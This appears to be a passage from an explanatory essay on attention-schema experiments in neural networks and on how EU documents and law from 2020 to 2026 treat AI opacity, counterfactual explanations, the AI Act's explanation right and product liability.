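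The schema was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When the noise turned every pixel outside the spotlight black, the agent could see where the spotlight was, and moving the square at random hardly affected the agent's performance. The square still contained information about the spotlight's position, so decoding that position from the square would not have shown that the agent was using the square.

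Other researchers have asked whether modelling one's own attention helps with modelling someone else's. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu and colleagues trained groups of networks to predict their own attention, and the groups became better at tasks that required coordination. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted this design for image classifiers with transformer attention. They trained one network to judge whether a pattern of attention came from another network or was a scrambled version, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

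| | Observed network has a schema | Observed network has none |
|---|---|---|
| Judging network has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Judging network has none | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging other networks, but its main effect was to make the network easier for others to judge. The schema didn't improve image classification. In a second task, two networks coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner continued to colour cautiously. Farrell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network with the schema was more predictable.

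The results suggest that a network becomes more regular by learning to predict itself, as Premakumar and colleagues propose. But the schema module also edits the network's attention by setting some of the values to zero, which doesn't happen in the networks without a schema. Patterns with many zeros might be easier to tell from scrambled ones even if the network had never predicted anything. A better comparison would be a network that edits its attention in the same way but gets no reward for predicting it.

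### Whether ordinary training would produce a self-model

Because engineers know where a designed self-model is, they can remove it and see what changes, which is much harder with a language model's predictions of its own answers. But knowing where a component is doesn't reveal everything it does. In Farrell's networks, the same learned module both predicts attention and helps to change it, so removing it would remove both functions. Wilterson and Graziano could easily read their attention schema because they had specified its contents, but they had not specified how the agent used it, which was encoded in the weights of a network with three layers of 200 neurons.

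Piefke and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that a self-model can arise without anyone rewarding it directly. But the researchers supplied much of the structure. They gave the agent a square the same size as the spotlight, started the square in the right place and allowed it only three kinds of movement. They also left out the record of past frames that Wilterson and Graziano's agents had, so the agent may have needed the square partly as a memory. Piefke and colleagues suggest giving an agent an unstructured resource next, which would be a fairer test of whether training can produce a schema.

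A network doesn't necessarily learn a self-model just because one would be useful. Wilterson and Graziano's agents would have benefited from tracking their own attention, and the main grid contained some of the information they needed, but without the second grid they didn't learn an adequate substitute. A larger network might have learned one. Language models are much larger, but a separate self-model may also be less useful to them, because a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and the chat template already marks which messages belong to its role. If the pattern in Piefke's experiment holds for language models, training is most likely to produce a self-model of states that affect the output but are hard to infer from the text.

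## What the European Commission's 2020 documents say about opacity

Researchers can study a neural network for years without fully understanding it, but someone whose loan application was refused by one needs to know why sooner, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing the reason for it. Four documents from 2020 deal with this problem. All are connected with the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, but only two state its position.

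Four documents from 2020 are relevant here, none of them binding. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), published in January, reviewed the technical research for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It carries a notice that it does not imply a policy position of the Commission. Two documents published on 19 February give the official view. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for a law on AI, and the Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accompanied it. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published on 17 July, is a checklist for companies by the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up this group, but its members worked independently, and the list carries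 a warning not to treat it as an official position.

### Three levels of transparency

Hamon and colleagues define transparency as the ability to see and examine every aspect of a system, and divide it into three levels. The table applies these levels to two language models whose developers have released the weights.

| Level | What people know | gpt-oss-120b | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The operations the model performs and the values of its parameters | Yes | Yes |
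| Specifications | The model's task, training data, training procedure and performance, in enough detail to rebuild it | In part | Mostly |
| Interpretability | The mechanisms behind the model's outputs | No | No |

Open models usually reach the first level, and research papers usually reach part of the second. Hamon and colleagues conclude that the third is generally "not achieved in current AI systems".

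The levels usefully separate publishing a model from understanding it. But Hamon and colleagues use "black box" in both of the senses that Rudin distinguishes. They first apply it to a model whose parameters are unknown, in contrast to a "white box", and two pages later to deep learning models with too many parameters to interpret. The model gpt-oss-120b is a black box only in the second sense.

Their conclusion about the third level still looks right for large neural networks, since Barez and colleagues find that many behaviours remain unexplained. The conclusion is too broad for AI systems in general, because some models are short lists of rules that anyone can read. The third level also combines two separate goals, understanding a model and showing that it respects human values such as fairness. A lender's rule that deducts 20 points from every applicant in one postcode is easy to understand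 but may still be unfair.

Developers can reach the second level without new science. Hamon and colleagues describe templates for them to fill in, including one for training data with seven headings, from the reason for collecting the data to the plan for maintaining it. A similar template for models covers the training method, the data and measures of performance. A reader can learn from these documents that a medical model was trained only on data from men aged 50 to 80, but not how the model reached its conclusion about one of those men.

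### The refused scholarship

Hamon and colleagues distinguish explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single decision. A *global* explanation covers the properties the model uses and how it combines them, the kind of data it can handle, and how its output becomes a decision. For example, a model that looks for tumours may produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it reports a tumour. A lower threshold misses fewer tumours but causes more false alarms.

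Researchers can explain a single decision by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most, or by giving a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In Hamon and colleagues' example, a university uses an AI system to award scholarships, and the system rejects a student whose average mark is 12.6. The system's explanation is that the student would have received the scholarship with an average above 14.

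Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the real input and $y'$ the desired decision, a program looks for the closest input $x'$ that produces this decision:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=y'$$

Somebody has to choose the function $d$, which measures how large the change is, and two choices can produce answers that are both true but give very different advice. Suppose the student's average covers ten subjects marked out of 20, with at least 7 in each. The student then needs slightly more than 14 extra marks in total. If $d$ adds up the squared changes, the program will suggest about 1.4 more marks in every subject. If $d$ counts how many subjects' marks change, it might suggest about 7 more in both maths and physics.

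Counterfactuals are unusually easy to check. Someone with access to the scholarship system can enter an average of 14.1 and see whether the decision changes, without examining any weights or activations. The explanation may still leave out what matters most to the student. Another system might give scholarships to everyone with an average above 14 and to every applicant from one favoured school. This student, who went elsewhere, would get the same explanation from both systems and would not learn from it that one of them favours a school.

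A counterfactual can also be useless to the person who receives it. In the same example, the system offers an alternative with a lower class average in physics, which a student can hardly control. It also requires a maths mark above 11, though the student already has 12.

### Querying a model or building a readable one

Hamon and colleagues describe two ways to make a model's decisions understandable. One, post-hoc explanation, is for models that nobody can read directly. Researchers reverse engineer the model by querying it with selected inputs, and often train a simpler, readable model to imitate its answers. The journalists who studied COMPAS took this approach. Rudin's objection to their conclusion applies generally, because a simple model can match the original model's answers without using the same information.

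Queries also can't provide the third level of transparency, which concerns mechanisms, because they only show how outputs depend on inputs. In the four-neuron XOR network from the discussion of theory, either pair of neurons gives the right answer in every case, so no query could distinguish the complete network from one that had lost a pair. Researchers who study activations can also use probes, which already existed in 2020, and causal edits. Hamon and colleagues leave these methods out, so their review treats an open network much like a withheld one.

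Hamon and colleagues warn readers not to take the results of the methods they cover as statements of fact, because most of these methods are themselves statistical and can be wrong. Later tests of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders support that warning.

The alternative is a model that people can understand from the start. Hamon and colleagues give a fair account of the dispute over whether this reduces accuracy. Developers usually choose complex models because they perform better, and making such a model easier to interpret often makes it perform worse. Rudin replies that a simple model with well-chosen inputs can perform just as well. A third view is that whether a model counts as complex depends on who is looking at it and why.

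Whether a neural network is needed probably depends on the task. Rudin's strongest evidence, her comparison with COMPAS, comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age and number of past crimes. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel. Even weight-sparse transformers trade some performance for readability at a given size. A university that awards scholarships based on a few marks is also working with a table of meaningful facts, and has no obvious need for a neural network.

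### Explainability by design

Hamon and colleagues recommend *explainability by design*, which means planning from the start of a product's life for the explanations that users or regulators will need. They consider this most important when a system learns from personal data or could harm people's fundamental rights. The idea resembles security by design, in which engineers consider possible attacks before writing a program instead of repairing it afterwards.

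The university could easily follow this advice for the scholarship by publishing a formula and refusing to use any model it couldn't explain. Following it for a chatbot would take more research, because nobody knows how to build a large language model whose answers people can fully explain, and Hamon and colleagues don't offer a method. A strict requirement would therefore mean giving up large neural networks for some decisions. That might be the right choice, but it is a bigger step than the phrase "by design" suggests.

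They also point out that different people need different explanations. A counterfactual about an average mark would help the student, who wants to know what to improve, but not an engineer who wants to find the component that caused a mistake or a certification body that wants to know whether the system fails in predictable ways.

The documents' strongest claim is that a sound explanation guarantees that the correlations a model has found are causal. This can't be right if a sound explanation just describes the model correctly. Suppose a lender's model has learned that people who apply at two in the morning repay less often. "You applied at two in the morning" may then be an accurate explanation of a refusal, even though applying at that hour doesn't cause anyone to default. An accurate explanation lets people notice and question such a correlation, but they need separate evidence about borrowers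 to find out whether it is causal.

Hamon and colleagues could reply that an explanation counts as sound only if it also agrees with what experts know about causes. The guarantee would then be true by definition, but regulators would still have to find out which explanations were sound. The claim also fits badly with the report's summary, which says there is no strong guarantee that learned correlations are causal. The abstract in the Joint Research Centre's catalogue, which lists the report under its subtitle, *From technical to policy solutions*, even says that explainability by design would guarantee respect for fundamental rights, but a lender could openly explain a discriminatory rule and still violate those rights.

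The report doesn't discuss self-models. It mentions conscious AI only among ideas that are "far from being achieved" and not relevant to current systems. This is understandable because the systems it describes identify butterflies, group bank customers, arrange advertisements or simulate sensor signals, and none of them answers questions about itself. A chatbot does, so a bank could ask one why it had rejected an application and pass the answer on to the applicant. The answer might describe how banks normally assess applications rather than what the network did, much as Claude described carrying the one when it had added two numbers in another way.

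### Why opacity weakens enforcement

In the White Paper, the European Commission treats opacity mainly as an obstacle to enforcing existing law. EU rules already prohibited discrimination in hiring, for example, whether or not an employer used AI. But the Commission argues that authorities and the people affected may be unable to verify how an AI system was involved in a decision, and therefore whether anyone broke the rules. The people affected may then struggle to get help from a court.

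A job applicant may suspect that an employer's software rejected her because of her ethnicity. If the software uses a simple scoring rule that the employer keeps secret, a court can order the employer to reveal it. If the software is a neural network that the employer doesn't understand, the court can order the employer to hand over the weights, but reading them won't show whether the network used her ethnicity. Someone would have to test the network, for instance by changing details in many applications and comparing the results.

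The Commission proposed new obligations only for high-risk systems. To count as high-risk, a system would normally have to be used both in a sector where serious risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that creates such a risk. A faulty program for booking hospital appointments would usually meet only the first condition. Systems used for recruitment, or to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, would always count as high-risk.

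For these systems, the Commission suggested six types of requirement:

- training data that are broad and representative enough
- records of the data, the programming and the training methods
- information about what the system can and can't do
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
- special rules for remote identification

The requirement to keep records is the Commission's main answer to opacity. Companies would have to describe their training data, document how they built and tested the system, and in some cases keep the data itself, so that authorities could trace a suspicious decision. In Hamon and colleagues' terms, this is transparency about specifications. None of the six requirements would make a company explain an individual decision to the person affected.

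One of the White Paper's examples suggests that its drafters were thinking of simpler systems. They wanted documentation to include the weights that designers give to particular parameters "at the outset". That makes sense for a scoring formula in which someone decides that income counts twice as much as age. But a neural network's initial weights are usually random numbers, which training then adjusts to the values the network uses.

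Records can still explain a lot. Hamon and colleagues describe the investigation of a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The logs showed that the car's software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It didn't register that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The investigators also found a serious fault in the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. Nobody had to interpret a neural network to reach these findings, but they don't explain why the software mistook a person for a vehicle. An engineer would need to know that to correct that particular error.

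Human oversight depends more heavily on explanations. The Commission suggests that only a person should be able to reject an application for social security benefits, and that a person should be able to review an automatic refusal of a credit card. Hamon and colleagues argue that this oversight works only if the reviewer can assess what the system did. A reviewer who sees only a low score must either trust it or repeat the assessment. The White Paper's requirements don't guarantee the reviewer more information than that.

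### The data protection supervisor's reply

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, already covered automated decisions in the EU. Organisations that make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. People can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision. But the words "obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a right by itself, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR included a right to an explanation. Hamon and colleagues deliberately stay out of that debate.

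The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, responded to the White Paper on 29 June. The EDPS (2020) disputed that existing law did not specifically cover transparency and human oversight in many sectors, and argued that the GDPR already requires both wherever an AI system processes personal data.

More broadly, the EDPS objected that the Commission had defined "high-risk" too narrowly. The GDPR imposes some duties on everyone who processes personal data and adds more as the risk rises, whereas the White Paper would apply all its new duties, but only to high-risk systems. The EDPS recommended minimum safeguards for every AI system, including documentation, openness about the system's goals, use and design, and a way for people to seek redress. It also criticised the White Paper for not mentioning the impact assessments that the GDPR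 requires before risky processing, and insisted that trade secrets are only a partial defence against demands for transparency.

These criticisms make a convincing case that the rules should cover more systems. A moderately important decision can affect many people, and nobody can be sure that an opaque system is low-risk without examining it. But disclosing a network's goals and design would not explain its outputs, so these safeguards would do more to reduce secrecy than to help people understand the network.

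### Who bears the cost of a missing explanation

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, people seeking compensation had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. National laws often require proof that somebody was at fault. The European Commission explains in its liability report how AI makes both kinds of claim harder. Victims may be unable to afford experts who can analyse the system, and may not get access to the algorithm and data unless the company they want to sue cooperates. Even with access, they may find an algorithm based on machine learning "difficult, if not impossible, to understand".

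One of the Commission's two groups of remedies would give people more information, for example by requiring developers, after an accident, to disclose a system's design parameters and a description of its data. The Commission accepts that people may not need to understand every step of a decision, but considers it crucial that they can understand how the system reached it. A description of the data would seldom be enough for people to understand this.

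Other remedies would reduce the need for an explanation. A court could presume that a company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. An expert group had suggested this for companies that ignored their legal safety obligations, and also raised the problem of companies that don't log the relevant data or refuse to share them. For AI that could cause serious harm in public places, such as self-driving cars and delivery drones, the Commission considered *strict liability*, under which the responsible party pays whether or not anyone was at fault, possibly with compulsory insurance.

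If a car controlled by a neural network hits someone, strict liability lets the victim be compensated without waiting for researchers to explain the network. In most EU countries the registered owner of a car is already strictly liable, and the insurer pays first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and may still need to prove a defect at that stage. This moves the burden of the missing explanation from an injured person to two companies with experts and lawyers. Strict liability also gives whoever pays a reason to make the system easier to investigate.

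This works best when the damage is obvious. A broken leg is damage whatever the car's network was doing, but whether a rejected job applicant was wronged depends on the reason for the rejection, so the law can't do without that reason.

### The checklist's two questions

The expert group's list turns general principles into questions that companies ask themselves. The European Commission reports that more than 350 stakeholders tested an earlier version. The final list divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication about the system's limits. Under traceability, companies ask whether they can identify the data and the model or rules behind a decision, and whether they keep adequate logs.

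The explainability section of the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI has only two questions: whether the company explained the system's decisions to its users, and whether it continuously surveys them to find out if they understand. The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledges that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, and calls the cases where it isn't "blackboxes". A company may then need other measures, such as traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do. How much explanation is needed depends on how serious a mistake would be.

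This is a realistic compromise, but the questions are weaker than the principle behind them. The section's introduction requires companies to explain decisions, as far as possible, to everyone affected, but the questions mention only users. If a university uses the scholarship system, its staff are the users, and the student is one of what the list elsewhere calls "subjects". The university could answer yes to both questions without telling the student anything.

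A survey is also a poor test of understanding, because people can be satisfied with a simple explanation that is wrong. Barez and colleagues propose testing interpretability methods by whether people predict a system's behaviour better with the explanation than without it, and that test would be more informative here too.

### What became law

The Commission proposed a law in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act. The Act keeps special obligations for high-risk systems, but instead of the White Paper's two-part test, it identifies them by a list of uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and by reference to existing product safety laws. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and limitations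 and, "where applicable", any technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.

Article 86 goes further than the White Paper by giving affected people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system used for one of the listed purposes (except critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Commission's proposal did not include this right, and the European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations.

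An employer might tell a rejected applicant that the system ranked her 40th out of 200, that recruiters interviewed the top 20, and that her score depended mainly on her experience. The employer can get the first two facts from its records. The third is a claim about the model, and if it comes from an unreliable post-hoc method, it could be false even if no one meant to mislead her.

The obligations for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *The National Law Review* in July 2026, the amending law entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act from Article 13, but it relies on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

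The GDPR turned out to be stronger than some lawyers had thought. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she would not find them intelligible. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

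The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is essentially a counterfactual explanation, and a company could give one for a network that nobody understands. The standard is sensible for a customer who wants to check for errors or improve her credit rating, and it rules out explanations that merely sound plausible. It leaves open how a company could describe the principles a neural network actually applied if a court wanted more.

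The EU also replaced its 1985 product liability directive. The new directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the directive requires the victim to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court will then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. A recital adds that people suing over an AI system don't have to explain its characteristics, or why these make proof difficult. The directive therefore treats the two senses of "black box" differently, with one presumption when evidence is withheld and another that can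 apply when a system is too complex to explain.

The new rules cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but discrimination alone does not create liability under them. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in national claims over harm involving AI, which might have helped the rejected job applicant. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.
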